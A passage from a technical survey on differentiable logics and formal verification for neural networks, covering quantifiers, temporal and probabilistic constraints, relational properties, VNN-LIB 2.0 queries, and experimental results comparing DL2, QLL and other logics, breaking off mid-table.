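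As printed, this definition doesn't work. As the ball shrinks, the integral tends to 0 for any bounded density and bounded formula. A value of 0 means "true" in DL2 and "false" in Gödel logic, so every "for all" would be true in DL2 and false in Gödel logic. Dividing by the probability of the ball fixes this. If the formula's value varies continuously and the density near the worst input is positive, the result is then the value at the worst input. Ślusarz and colleagues evidently meant this, since they present DL2's search for the worst perturbation as a special case.

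With this reading, "for all" can be expressed, and its value tracks the truth about as well as the underlying logic does at a single input. But the loss can depend on whether an engineer writes one rule or two. "For all x, A and B" means the same as "for all x, A, and for all x, B". Suppose A fails by 1 at one input, B fails by 1 at another, and both hold everywhere else. Under DL2, the first version has a loss of 1, because no single input breaks both rules. The second has a loss of 2, because it adds the worst case for each rule. Ślusarz and colleagues found that only Gödel logic, which computes "and" as a plain minimum, always gives both versions the same value.

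Their experiments provide little evidence about whether the quantifier is trainable. They trained a small classifier of handwritten digits for robustness, but they sampled inputs at random and left searching for the worst input to future work.

### Soft quantifiers and a hidden bad input

A maximum trains the network on one input at a time, while an average uses all of them but can hide a violation. Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, proposes a family of quantifiers between these extremes. If a(x) is the degree of truth at input x, from 0 to ∞, then

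> "for all" = (average of a(x)^(−p))^(−1/p)
>
> "there exists" = (average of a(x)^p)^(1/p)

The average runs over a probability distribution on the inputs, and a larger p makes the quantifier stricter. An average doesn't grow with the number of inputs, so it avoids the problem of sample size. Negation also relates the two quantifiers in the usual way, so "not every input is safe" has the same value as "some input is unsafe".

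QLL's degree of truth is e^(−loss). In terms of losses, "for all" therefore becomes

> (1/p) · log(average of e^(p · loss))

which is QLL's soft "and" with a correction for the number of parts.

Suppose we test a network on 1,000 encounters. The rule holds comfortably in 999 of them, each with a loss of −1, and the network gives unsafe advice in the other, with a loss of 2.

| Treatment of "for all" | Loss | Share of the gradient on the unsafe encounter |
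| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | −0.997 | 0.1% |
| Soft, p = 1 | −0.98 | 2% |
| Soft, p = 2 | −0.83 | 29% |
| Soft, p = 5 | 0.62 | 99.97% |
| Maximum | 2 | 100% |

The average is almost the same as for a perfectly safe network, and training on it would spend nearly all its effort on encounters that are already fine. In this example, the sign of the soft loss correctly indicates a violation once p exceeds about 3.4. (DL2's average would not be negative, because it counts safe encounters as 0. It would be 0.002, which is correct but easy to overlook.)

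The hardness p we need depends on how rare and how severe the violations are. If a share q of the inputs has a loss of L and the rest are comfortably safe, p must exceed roughly log(1/q)/L. If one encounter in a million has a loss of 2, this threshold is about 7. If the loss is only 0.1, the threshold is about 138, and the soft quantifier then behaves almost exactly like a maximum.

A soft quantifier doesn't remove the need for a search either. Nobody can compute the average over a continuous region of encounters exactly, so a program would estimate it from samples. If one encounter in a million is unsafe, a sample of 1,000 has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. PGD can have a better chance of finding one because it follows the slope of the loss towards the unsafe encounters.

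Even in the limit of infinite p, "for all" only means "almost everywhere", so a set of bad inputs with probability zero has no effect on the value. This matters less for a ReLU network because its output changes continuously. If the network clearly breaks a rule at one input, it also breaks it in a small neighbourhood, which has positive probability if the distribution covers the whole region, as a uniform distribution does. But a distribution estimated from flight data may give certain encounters no probability, and then even a large region of unsafe advice would not affect the value.

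Capucci had no proof system for these quantifiers, and two attempts to fit them into the standard categorical theory of quantifiers failed. In the talk abstract *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, Capucci (2025) promised to sketch a semantics for QLL with quantifiers. By 2026, Capucci and colleagues were planning a calculus in which each variable has its own softness. Ordinary property-driven training already mixes two quantifiers, since it takes the worst input in each region but averages over the training examples. A single formula in the planned logic could express both.

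### "There exists"

An engineer might require that the network advise a strong left turn in at least one encounter, to rule out a network that never produces that output. To train for this, the program searches for the input with the *lowest* loss and then changes the weights to lower the loss at that input further.

PGD's errors are harmless here, because finding one encounter with the required advice proves the formula true, even if the search missed others. With "for all", finding no violation does not prove the formula, because the search may have missed one.

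Verifiers can also check "there exists" statements directly. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that the original VNN-LIB language supports only satisfaction queries, which test whether some input meets a list of conditions. The requirement about strong left turns is such a query. To check a "for all" formula, someone must first negate it and have the verifier search for a counterexample.

### For every state, some action

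Many safety requirements combine the two quantifiers. Recall the certificate B, a learned function that marks the acceptable states of a system with values of zero or less. Before anyone has built a controller, it makes sense to ask whether every acceptable state has *some* action that leads to another acceptable state:

> ∀s. B(s) ≤ 0 → ∃a. B(next(s, a)) ≤ 0

If the system can choose among only five actions, the inner "there exists" is an "or" with five parts, one for each action. A differentiable logic can translate this "or", and a verifier can search for an acceptable state from which all five actions lead to unacceptable states.

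A continuous action, such as a braking force, is much harder to handle. Training would have to search for the state whose best action has the highest loss, and evaluating each state would take an inner search for its best action. If each search takes 50 steps, one run of the outer search needs 2,500 inner steps, before any restarts. The result is also neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss, because it comes out too high if the inner search misses a safe action and too low if the outer search misses a dangerous state.

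Verifiers have trouble with this formula as well. VNN-LIB's original version is part of a quantifier-free language of linear arithmetic, whose only quantifier is the implicit "is there an input such that …". Negating the formula above gives "there is an acceptable state such that *every* action leads to an unacceptable one", which still contains a "for all". If all the functions are piecewise linear, one can in principle rewrite the formula without the inner quantifier, but the result can be enormous.

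LDL can state the formula because it allows nested quantifiers. The experiments with LDL covered only robustness, however, so they give no evidence that training with this formula works.

The practical solution is to train a controller c that chooses the action, and to replace "some action a" with c(s):

> ∀s. B(s) ≤ 0 → B(next(s, c(s))) ≤ 0

This is an ordinary "for all" formula, which PGD and verifiers can handle. If it is true, the original is also true, because the controller supplies the action. If it is false, the original may still be true, because a safe action may exist that the controller doesn't choose. This limitation is usually acceptable, since the system needs a controller anyway. Trying a fixed list of, say, 20 braking forces works the same way, with an "or" of 20 parts in place of the controller.

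### One specification for training, verification and proof

Even when a formula can be written, people often write it separately as a loss in Python, a query for a verifier and perhaps a theorem about the whole system. Vehicle, which came from the same research group as LDL, is a language and compiler meant to keep these versions consistent. Among the existing tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare, only Vehicle supports training. CAISAR, the tool most similar to it, connects to many more verifiers.

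Capucci and colleagues print a complete Vehicle specification of robustness for handwritten digits. Its central line is

> forall perturbation . boundedByEpsilon perturbation and validImage (image + perturbation) => advises (image + perturbation) label

The names stand for short definitions elsewhere in the file. "Advises", for instance, means that the given digit scores at least as high as every other digit. Types specify that an image has 28 by 28 numbers and that a label is one of ten digits. If an engineer refers to an eleventh digit or adds images of different sizes, the type checker can report the mistake before training or verification starts.

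Types also separate the two kinds of "for all". The "for all" in "boundedByEpsilon" ranges over the 784 pixel positions, so it expands into an "and". The variable "perturbation" is a whole image of real numbers, which can take infinitely many values, so a "for all" over it needs a search or a proof.

From this one file, Vehicle can produce three things:

- A loss function for training. The file defines the differentiable logic too, with a value for "true" and a rule for each connective, so an engineer can switch from DL2 to QLL without touching the specification.
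- Queries for a verifier, which ask whether an allowed perturbation makes another digit score higher. Written by hand in the original VNN-LIB, a single robustness property takes a couple of thousand lines.
- Code for a proof assistant such as Agda, where a person can use the verified property in a proof about the surrounding program.

A shared source removes copying errors like the misplaced 60 ft/s, but the three versions still aren't equivalent, because the loss uses approximate connectives and a search that can miss inputs. The verifier checks the exact formula on the whole region.

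Some formulas also suit one target and not another:

| Part of a specification | In training | In a verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "For every digit" | an "and" | an "and" |
| "For every input in a box" | PGD, which can miss violations | standard |
| Precondition "speed of A ≤ speed of B" | needs a special projection or a substitution | linear, so possible in principle |
| Postcondition that multiplies two outputs | easy, because a product has a gradient | difficult, because most verifiers expect linear conditions |
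| "For every state, some action", with continuous actions | nested searches with no guaranteed bound | no direct query |

A proof assistant can express every formula in this table, but it usually can't prove them for a network with thousands of weights without help. Vehicle therefore uses a verifier for the network's property and the proof assistant for the program around the network.

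## Can they express time, probability, several runs and the inside of the network?

The formulas in the last section mostly compared numbers at the output of a single run of a network. Engineers also want to specify how a system behaves over a whole flight, how likely an outcome is, how two runs compare and what happens in the hidden layers. For each of these, an existing logic comes close to expressing what they need, though it is not always one designed for training networks.

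### Time

A rule about a whole encounter could be that the two aircraft stay at least 1 km apart for the next 20 seconds:

> □[0,20] (distance ≥ 1 km)

The box means "always", and the numbers give the time window in seconds. The formula is written in Signal Temporal Logic (STL). Besides the "and" and "or" already introduced, STL has "eventually", written ◇, and "until", written U. As before, the score of each comparison is its margin. "Always" takes the smallest margin in the window, and "eventually" takes the largest. The logical loss is the negative of the result.

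Suppose the distance is 1.2 km now, 0.9 km after 10 seconds and 1.5 km after 20 seconds.

- "Always at least 1 km" has margins of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The smallest is −0.1, so the formula is false.
- "Eventually at least 1.4 km" has margins of −0.2, −0.5 and 0.1. The largest is 0.1, so the formula is true.
- "At least 1 km until at least 1.4 km" needs a moment when the distance reaches 1.4 km, with no breach of the 1 km limit up to then. Each moment scores the smaller of its own 1.4 km margin and the worst 1 km margin so far, which gives −0.2, −0.5 and −0.1. The best of these is −0.1, so the formula is false. The aircraft did get 1.4 km apart, but only after coming too close.

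Comparisons of differentiable logics usually leave out temporal operators. Flinkow and colleagues, for example, tested the STL connectives on images, which don't change over time. The rows labelled "STL" in the earlier tables therefore cover only its "and" and "or" and are not evidence about temporal rules.

Work on full STL comes mainly from robotics. In *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020), Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone turned STL formulas into computation graphs so that ordinary deep-learning software could calculate their gradients. They assumed evenly spaced samples. In *GradSTL* (2025), Chevallier, Smola and colleagues removed this assumption by shifting the time window during evaluation. To check whether a speed exceeds 20 at some point between 5 and 10 seconds from now, their program starts with the window [5, 10]. If the next sample comes 2.3 seconds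 later, it subtracts 2.3 from both ends. A sample counts if the window contains 0 when the program reaches that sample. They defined all of this in the proof assistant Isabelle, proved that the gradient is correct, and generated the program from those definitions.

Their main example is a simulated medical robot with 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, bring it to a patient's bed and return to its dock. It must spend 5 seconds at each stop, keep to a speed limit and avoid the furniture. After 500 optimisation steps, a path with 50 unevenly spaced samples satisfied the formula. The optimiser adjusted the path's points directly, so the experiment involved no neural network.

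Gradients need a smoother rule than the plain minimum, which trains only one moment at a time. GradSTL uses

> smooth max of a and b = γ · log(e^(a/γ) + e^(b/γ))

and the matching minimum. Apart from the sign, these are QLL's soft connectives with hardness p = 1/γ, and they make the same kind of error. Chevallier and colleagues prove that their value has the right sign in the limit as γ goes to 0, but training uses a positive γ. The error also grows with the number of samples. Suppose the distance stays at 1.3 km for all three samples, so that "eventually at least 1.4 km" is false by 0.1. With γ = 0.1, the smooth value is −0.1 + 0.1 · log 3, or +0.01, which wrongly indicates that the aircraft reached 1.4 km. With more samples, the value would rise further.

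(GradSTL has another peculiarity. It also turns the check of whether the window has opened into a number, measured in seconds, and puts it into the same minimum and maximum as the distances. By the printed definition, if the 1 km rule fails by 0.1 km exactly when the window opens and holds afterwards, the unsmoothed value is 0 instead of −0.1. A value of 0 leaves the truth of the formula open, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, but the first sample then has no influence on the search.)

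*Backward through Time, Algebraically* (Kogkalidis, 2026) examines temporal formulas under 16 sets of connectives. The fuzzy logics keep the gradient problems described earlier. Gödel's minimum passes a gradient to only one moment, Łukasiewicz's gradient vanishes, and the product's gradient shrinks with every time step. A theorem shows that every continuous fuzzy "and" is built from these three types. Log-sum-exp avoids all three problems, but its value depends on the length of the signal. Kogkalidis therefore replaces the sum inside the logarithm with an average, which gives *mellowmax*. If a condition holds by the same margin throughout, the value of "always" is then exactly that margin, however long the signal is.

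This is the same formula as Capucci's soft quantifier, so it can hide a bad moment in the same way. The table applies several treatments to two false formulas, for which a correct value must be negative. Each smooth rule here can be wrong by at most 0.11 km.

| Treatment | "Always ≥ 1 km" for 1.2, 0.9, 1.5 km | "Eventually ≥ 1.4 km" for 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact minimum and maximum | −0.100 | −0.100 |
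| Log-sum-exp | −0.105 | +0.010 |
| Log-sum-exp, with the maximum shifted down | −0.105 | −0.100 |
| Mellowmax | +0.005 | −0.100 |
| Sparsemax | −0.101 | −0.100 |

The last row comes from *SparseMax-∂STL* (Damera, Matheu and colleagues, 2026). Its rule gives each moment a weight, with a penalty that spreads the weight over moments whose values nearly tie for the extreme. Moments with values further from the extreme get a weight of exactly zero. The paper proves that the result never exceeds the exact value, so a positive result guarantees that the formula is true at the sampled moments.

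Shifting log-sum-exp down by its largest possible error gives the same guarantee, but over a long task little of the gradient falls on the violation. In one simulation, a robot arm spent about a third of a second in a zone reserved for a person, then waited just outside it. When the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds, the share of the gradient on the violating moments fell from 22% to 4% under the shifted log-sum-exp, because the rest was spread over thousands of harmless waiting moments. Under sparsemax, the share stayed at 100%.

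The wrong sign also matters in practice. Damera and colleagues used an optimiser to find a low-effort path on which a wheeled robot stays out of one region until it has reached another. With plain log-sum-exp, every constraint appeared to hold, but the path cut 5.8 cm into the forbidden region. With sparsemax, the robot stayed 8.7 cm outside it. Sparsemax is conservative, so it can reject a path that is safe by only a narrow margin.

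All of these results concern one path from a fixed starting point. A learned controller should be safe from every starting point in a region:

> ∀s₀ in the region. □[0,20] (distance ≥ 1 km)

Here the path comes from applying the network repeatedly, and gradients must pass back through every step. STL cannot express "for every starting point", so PGD would again have to search for the worst one. STL also checks only the sampled moments. Two aircraft approaching each other at 500 m/s cover 5 km between samples 10 seconds apart, so they could pass within metres of each other without violating the formula. The certificates described earlier avoid both problems by reducing safety over time to a rule about one step, but somebody has to find a certificate.

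### Why a truth value of 0.7 is not a probability

A fuzzy truth value of 0.7 for "the intruder is close" means that "close" describes the situation fairly well, whereas a probability of 0.7 that the intruder is within 1 km means that it either is or isn't within that distance, and we don't know which. Flinkow and colleagues had this difference in mind when they questioned fuzzy logics in 2023.

The difference shows up as soon as we combine statements. Let A have the value 0.7, so that "not A" has 0.3.

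| Rule | A and not A | A and A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0 | 0.7 |
| Gödel | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0.4 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.24 | 0.58 |

A better fuzzy rule would not solve this. If A and B each have a probability of 0.7, "A and B" can have any probability from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how much the two events overlap. A fuzzy "and" calculates its result from the two numbers alone, so it cannot account for the overlap. Gödel's rule is right if the events overlap as much as possible, the product rule if they are independent, and Łukasiewicz's rule if they overlap as little as possible.

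Some rules about probabilities need no new logic. The rule "Within 1 km, the probability of 'clear' is at most 1%" compares one output with a constant, so DL2 can translate it directly. Translation becomes difficult when the event is a compound formula.

### Semantic loss and DeepProbLog

*Semantic loss* handles such events by listing the possible cases. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines it for a formula over true-or-false variables, where the network gives each variable i a probability pᵢ:

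> loss = −log (total probability of all assignments that satisfy the formula)

An assignment makes each variable true or false. Its probability is the product of pᵢ for the variables it makes true and 1 − pᵢ for those it makes false. Suppose a network gives "left", "right" and "clear" separate probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, and the formula requires exactly one of them to be true. Three of the eight assignments satisfy it:

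> 0.7 · 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.465

The loss is −ln 0.465, or about 0.77. "A and not A" has no satisfying assignment, so its probability is 0. Unlike in DL2, two formulas with the same meaning always get the same loss, because the same assignments satisfy them.

DeepProbLog (Manhaeve et al., 2018) applies the same idea to logic programs, which consist of facts and "if … then" rules. A neural network supplies the probabilities of some of the facts. In a standard example, the training data are pairs of images of handwritten digits, each pair labelled only with the sum of its digits. Suppose the correct sum is 3, and the network assigns the first image probability 0.8 of being a 1 and 0.2 of being a 2, and the second image 0.3 of being a 1 and 0.7 of being a 2. The probability that the sum is 3 is then 0.8 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.3 = 0.62. Training raises this probability,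 which teaches the network to recognise individual digits.

*Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) describes the calculation as *weighted model counting*, where a "model" is a satisfying assignment. This can take a lot of computation, since even thirty variables have about a billion assignments. Programs can often avoid listing them all by reorganising the formula so that many cases share partial sums, but no known method is fast for every formula.

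Semantic loss also fits some systems better than others. A natural translation of the 1 km rule is that the advice is not "clear". Suppose the network gives "clear" 40%, "left" 30% and "right" 30%, so the loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.51. The system takes the most probable option, so it advises "clear", which is unsafe. If the network instead gives "clear" 45%, "left" 50% and "right" 5%, the advice is safe, but the loss is higher, at 0.60. The loss is therefore adequate, in the last section's sense, for a system that draws its advice at random from these probabilities, but not for one that always takes the most probable option.

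Another gap is probability over the inputs. Whether "at most one encounter in a million ends in unsafe advice" holds depends on how often each kind of encounter happens, and the network's outputs contain no information about that. Training with semantic loss also does not ensure that events the network assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

### The independence assumption

Multiplying the probabilities treats the variables as independent given the input. This makes the calculation manageable but limits what the network can express.

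In the digit example, suppose that the sum is 3 and the images are too blurred to tell which is the 1 and which is the 2. The right distribution gives "1 and 2" and "2 and 1" a probability of 50% each, so the sum is certain to be 3. A network with independent outputs can't represent this distribution. If it gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1 and a 50% chance of being a 2, then "1 and 1" and "2 and 2" also get a probability of 25% each, and the probability of the correct sum is only 50%. To raise that to 100%, the network has to assign a probability of 100% to one of the two readings, although nothing in the images favors it over the other.

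*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) proves that the assumption biases such systems towards confident answers in this way. It also shows that the independent distributions that satisfy a formula generally form a disconnected set. In the example, the set is two isolated points, one for each reading, and gradient descent can't move from one to the other without first raising the loss.

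*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under independence, a model can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. The proof responds to some researchers who doubted that the assumption matters much in practice, and who argued that the right belief is close to certainty anyway if the images are clear. The paper is mainly about *reasoning shortcuts*, where a system gets the right final answer for the wrong reasons. If every training pair of digits adds up to 3, a network that reads all 1s as 2s and all 2s as 1s gets every sum right. A model that could spread its belief over both readings would at least show that the data don't determine which one is right.

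This proof shows that the limit exists, but its effect depends on how ambiguous the data are. Dropping the independence assumption makes the calculation much harder. One compromise is to mix a few independent distributions, and two are enough for the blurred digits, one for each reading. Other approaches put the probabilities into a special output layer.

For collision avoidance, the 2023 doubt about fuzzy logic was only partly justified. Probabilistic logics suit uncertain facts, such as whether an image shows a 1. A rule that compares two scores contains none, and DL2 or QLL describes it more directly.

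### Comparing several runs

Monotonicity, fairness and global robustness compare two runs of the same network. Any logic with comparisons can express these properties for training, because a loss can contain both f(x) and f(x′). For monotonicity, which requires f(x) ≤ f(x′), DL2's loss is max(f(x) − f(x′), 0).

The harder part is the search for the worst pair, since the two inputs have to stay in the right relation to each other. A substitution solves this in all three cases:

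| Property | What the search varies | What must hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monotonicity in input i | an input x and an increase t ≥ 0 | f(x) ≤ f(x with t added to input i) |
| Fairness | the permitted features k and two versions s, s′ of the sensitive ones | class(f(k, s)) = class(f(k, s′)) |
| Global robustness | an input x and a shift d, with every part of d at most ε in size | ‖f(x) − f(x + d)‖ ≤ δ |

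Each row gives PGD a box to search, apart from a small correction where the second input would leave the permitted range.

"The same class" still has to be written as comparisons. Suppose a loan network approves an application when its score is positive. Two applicants get the same decision if both scores are at least 0 or both are at most 0. If their scores are 0.3 and −0.2, DL2 gives the first option a loss of 0.2 and the second a loss of 0.3, then multiplies them to get 0.06. The gradient lowers the higher score and raises the lower one. If gradient descent could change the scores directly, the refused applicant's would cross zero first and both would get the loan. The formula only requires equal treatment, so it does not determine which decision was wrong. A network that refuses everyone would also satisfy it, as well as monotonicity and global robustness, and only the prediction loss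 penalizes that.

There is some evidence that such training works. Flinkow and colleagues report that in the original DL2 experiments, training with the Lipschitz version of robustness as a constraint on pairs of clothing images raised the share of satisfied cases from 5.62% to 99.78%. But the test used pairs from the data set, so it gives no guarantee for other pairs.

Relational verifiers prove such a property by tracking the difference between the two runs. Running an ordinary verifier on two copies of the network isn't enough. Suppose a neuron's input can be anywhere from 0 to 10 in both runs. A verifier that bounds each run separately can conclude only that the two values differ by at most 10, even if the network's inputs differ by only 0.01. In a linear layer, the biases cancel, so the difference between the outputs depends only on the weights and the difference between the inputs.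 At a ReLU, the difference can shrink, possibly to zero, but it can't grow or change sign.

These bounds are often too loose, so the verifier has to divide the problem into cases. Ordinary verifiers divide it by whether one ReLU is on or off. SABRE, the verifier in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, instead divides it by whether the difference at a neuron is positive or negative. On 817 problems with aircraft networks and image classifiers, SABRE solved more problems, and solved them faster, than methods that split on single neurons. It is still incomplete, because the sign of a difference doesn't determine whether either ReLU is on, so some approximation error can remain however often SABRE splits.

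### Rules about the inside of the network

A rule about hidden activations is easy to write. With zⱼ(x) as the input to the ReLU of neuron j, the rule "neuron j is on whenever the intruder is near" becomes

> ∀x. distance(x) < 1 km → zⱼ(x) > 0

DL2 and QLL can translate this like any other comparison. Using the ReLU's input in the formula matters because the output of an inactive ReLU stays at zero when the input changes slightly. A loss based on the output would therefore have no gradient where the neuron needs correction.

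Activation patterns in the precondition are harder to train with. The inputs that activate a certain set of neurons don't form a box, so there is no simple way to restrict PGD to them. The set of such inputs also changes whenever training changes the weights. If we move the pattern to the postcondition, as with the confidence rule in the last section, the network can satisfy the formula by never producing the pattern.

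Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a different kind of internal property. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own. To test a circuit C, they fix all other activations at constant values, such as zero, and check whether the output stays nearly the same. They usually do this for a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require it for every input in a region:

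> ∀x in the region. ‖f_C(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

Here f_C is the network with everything outside the circuit held constant. They combine f_C and f side by side into one network, with the same input going to both, and give it to an ordinary verifier. This turns a question about the inside of one network into a comparison of two networks. To find a small circuit, their program starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the formula.

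When the program checked only sampled inputs, between 9.5% and 46.5% of the circuits it found were robust over the whole region, depending on the data set. With the verifier, 100% were, because the program accepted only circuits proven robust. These circuits were slightly larger and took far longer to find. On one set of photographs, they had about 19 filters instead of 16 and took about 50 minutes each instead of a quarter of a second.

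Even a proven circuit may not be the smallest one. In some networks, removing any single component breaks the circuit, but removing two together does not, because their effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that their search does not return such a circuit under certain conditions. One condition is that the formula also holds when the activations outside the circuit vary over a sufficiently large region, instead of being held constant.

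These experiments used only small vision models, and the method analyses a network after training. The formula for one chosen circuit could also serve as a loss. The claim that some small circuit explains the behaviour is much harder to turn into a loss, because it is an "or" over every possible part of the network. Proving a circuit shows which components matter, but people still have to work out what those components represent.

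### What a verifier's query can now state

VNN-LIB 2.0 was designed for properties like these. A query in the language of Roy and colleagues has a version number, a list of networks and a list of assertions about their inputs, outputs and hidden values. Leaving out the version line, this query looks for a violation of monotonicity in a network with two inputs:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
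  (declare-output Y real [1,1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1,2])
  (declare-output V real [1,1]))
(assert (<= X[0,0] U[0,0]))
(assert (== X[0,1] U[0,1]))
(assert (> Y[0,0] V[0,0]))
```

The line "equal-to f" declares g as a second run of the same network. The first two assertions require the first input to be at least as large in the second run and the other input to be the same. The third requires the output to be lower in the second run. If the verifier proves that no inputs satisfy all three, the network is monotonic in its first input.

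"Isomorphic-to" declares a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained version. Both declarations let the verifier reuse bounds from one network for the other. It could not do this when people merged the copies into one large network beforehand. "Declare-hidden" names the values inside a layer so that assertions can refer to them.

The word "real" sets the numeric type. If it is replaced with "float32", the query is about the rounded numbers that the deployed program uses. By writing "real", the author explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the proof may not cover the running program. The first version of the language could not express this choice.

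The language can describe a short stretch of time. To check three steps of a controller, a user declares three copies of the controller and adds assertions that link each step's outputs to the next step's inputs. This works for a fixed number of steps, if simple arithmetic or another network can describe how the aircraft moves.

As in the first version, a query has no quantifiers of its own, so it can't express "for every state, some action" when actions are continuous. It also can't express probabilities over inputs or temporal operators such as "always" and "until". Verifiers don't have to support the whole language, and a tool may declare that it accepts only queries about a single network.

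Verification queries and training logics can each express things the other can't. VNN-LIB 2.0 is better at describing networks because it has notation for multiple copies of a network, hidden layers and number types. DL2 and QLL have no notation for these, although a programmer can add a second run or a hidden value to a loss by hand. Among the training logics, LDL supports nested quantifiers, STL supports time and semantic loss supports probability, none of which a query can express. Vehicle can compile one specification for both training and verification, but only if the specification uses features that both support.

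The table sets each kind of property against the nearest training logic. For most rows the weakest column is the last one.

| Property | Nearest logic | Writable? | Adequate? | Trainable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rule for every input in a box | DL2, QLL | yes, with "for all" left to PGD | at each input: DL2 exactly, QLL nearly | yes, for many rules |
| "For every state, some action" | LDL | yes | as good as the connectives chosen | no direct evidence |
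| A rule over time, for one path | full STL | yes | at sampled moments: exact with min and max, cautious with sparsemax | yes, by adjusting the path itself |
| A rule over time, for every starting point | full STL with PGD | only partly, because STL lacks this "for all" | for each path separately | no direct evidence |
| Probability of a compound event | semantic loss, DeepProbLog | yes, for true-or-false variables | for random outputs, but not for "highest score wins" | yes, with a bias towards certainty |
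| Two runs of one network | DL2, QLL | yes, if someone adds the second run by hand | as for one run | yes, on pairs from a data set |
| Hidden activations in the postcondition | DL2, QLL | yes | as for outputs | no direct evidence |
| Hidden activations in the precondition | DL2, QLL | only by moving them to the postcondition | as for outputs | doubtful, because the network can avoid the pattern |

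## Do networks trained with logical constraints pass formal verification?

Networks trained with logical constraints usually pass verification more often than networks trained on examples alone, but seldom in every case. The size of the improvement depends on the property, the logic and the random seed used in training. Networks also appear to satisfy their constraints much more often when checked with test data or attacks than when checked with a verifier.

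### Results before verification

In their 2023 comparison of differentiable logics, Flinkow and colleagues checked the rules on the test images but did not search nearby inputs for violations. They made learning harder than usual to give the logics room to help. For CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, they used half of the training images and mislabelled a tenth of them. An ordinarily trained network satisfied the class rules, such as the one about cars, trucks and dogs, on 48.65% of the test images. DL2 raised this to 52.21%, and the fuzzy implications to between 73% and 91%. Accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the ordinary network's 79%.

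On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images, the gains were less reliable. Two of the nine logics lowered the share from 84% to about 80%. Łukasiewicz's implication raised the share to 97% but lowered accuracy by 13 points. All these figures are probably a little optimistic, because the same two scores were used to choose which value of λ and which of the last ten training rounds to report.

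*Comparing differentiable logics for learning with logical constraints* (Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan, 2024), the version of this study published in a journal in 2025, added a neural network verifier. In their paper on the drone controller, Flinkow and colleagues cite this version as confirmation that loss-based training gives almost no formal guarantees.

The drone experiments tested the rules with PGD attacks rather than a verifier. The table gives the satisfaction of each rule under these attacks. The last column compares the controller's prediction error after DL2 training with the error after ordinary training.

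| Rule | Ordinary training | DL2 | Best fuzzy logic | Error with DL2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far above the line: pitch down | 34.38% | 98.44% | 98.44% | 1.8 times |
| Near the line at a suitable angle: intermediate output | 0% | 95.31% | 85.94% | 2.9 times |
| Just above the line, fast and pitching down: pitch up | 0% | 95.31% | 92.19% | 3.4 times |
| Near the line: Lipschitz robustness | 0% | 71.88% | 93.75% | 5.1 times |

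Every percentage here is a multiple of 1/64, so the tests probably used 64 points. A score of 98.44% would then mean the attack broke the rule at one of them. The output covers a range of only 0.012. The typical error was 3% of that range after ordinary training and between 6% and 18% after property-driven training, which could matter for a drone that has to follow a line. The controller has 96 hidden neurons, fewer than an ACAS Xu network, so a verifier could probably prove or disprove at least the first three rules.

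### The QLL study of 2026

The most informative experiments are those that Flinkow and colleagues published with Quantitative Linear Logic, because they measured the same networks with attacks and with a verifier. They used handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing images and 340 photographs of dice, and trained for four main properties:

- *Strong classification robustness*: the score of the right class stays above a fixed threshold.
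- *Classification robustness*: the right class keeps the highest score.
- *Clothing/footwear*: a garment's own class scores at least as high as every footwear class, and the reverse holds for shoes.
- *Exactly one*: for each pair of opposite faces of a die, the network reports exactly one as visible.

Each property had to hold for every change to an image of up to 0.1 or 0.2 per pixel for digits and clothing (on a scale from 0 to 1) and up to 4/255 for dice. The researchers trained every network five times with different random seeds, for 100 rounds each, and did not tune the settings for each logic. They then ran Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per image.

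An attack maximizes a loss, and the choice of loss greatly affected the results. In the table, the "own attack" uses the logic the network was trained with, and the "QLL attack" uses QLL for every network. The softness parameter is 5 for both STL and QLL. The number after ± is the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Property and images | Logic in training | Own attack | QLL attack | Verified | Undecided |
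| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classification robustness, digits | none | – | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gödel | 94.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| | DL2 | 70.4% | 23.1% | 10.4 ± 21.6% | 26.4% |
| | STL | 68.5% | 8.2% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| | QLL | 67.7% | 67.8% | 46.0 ± 23.2% | 30.0% |
| Clothing/footwear | none | – | 35.8% | 19.0% | 1.8% |
| | DL2 | 99.8% | 61.8% | 31.0 ± 19.0% | 36.6% |
| | STL | 99.8% | 56.2% | 25.8 ± 11.9% | 35.0% |
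| | QLL | 99.0% | 99.0% | 87.2 ± 12.3% | 12.0% |
| Exactly one, dice | none | – | 25.6% | 6.2 ± 6.2% | 5.6% |
| | DL2 | 90.0% | 34.1% | 3.2 ± 3.0% | 6.5% |
| | STL | 41.8% | 44.7% | 10.6 ± 9.1% | 4.4% |
| | QLL | 51.5% | 49.7% | 14.7 ± 10.3% | 5.9% |
| Strong robustness, digits | none | – | 19.3% | 2.0 ± 1.9% | 14.2% |
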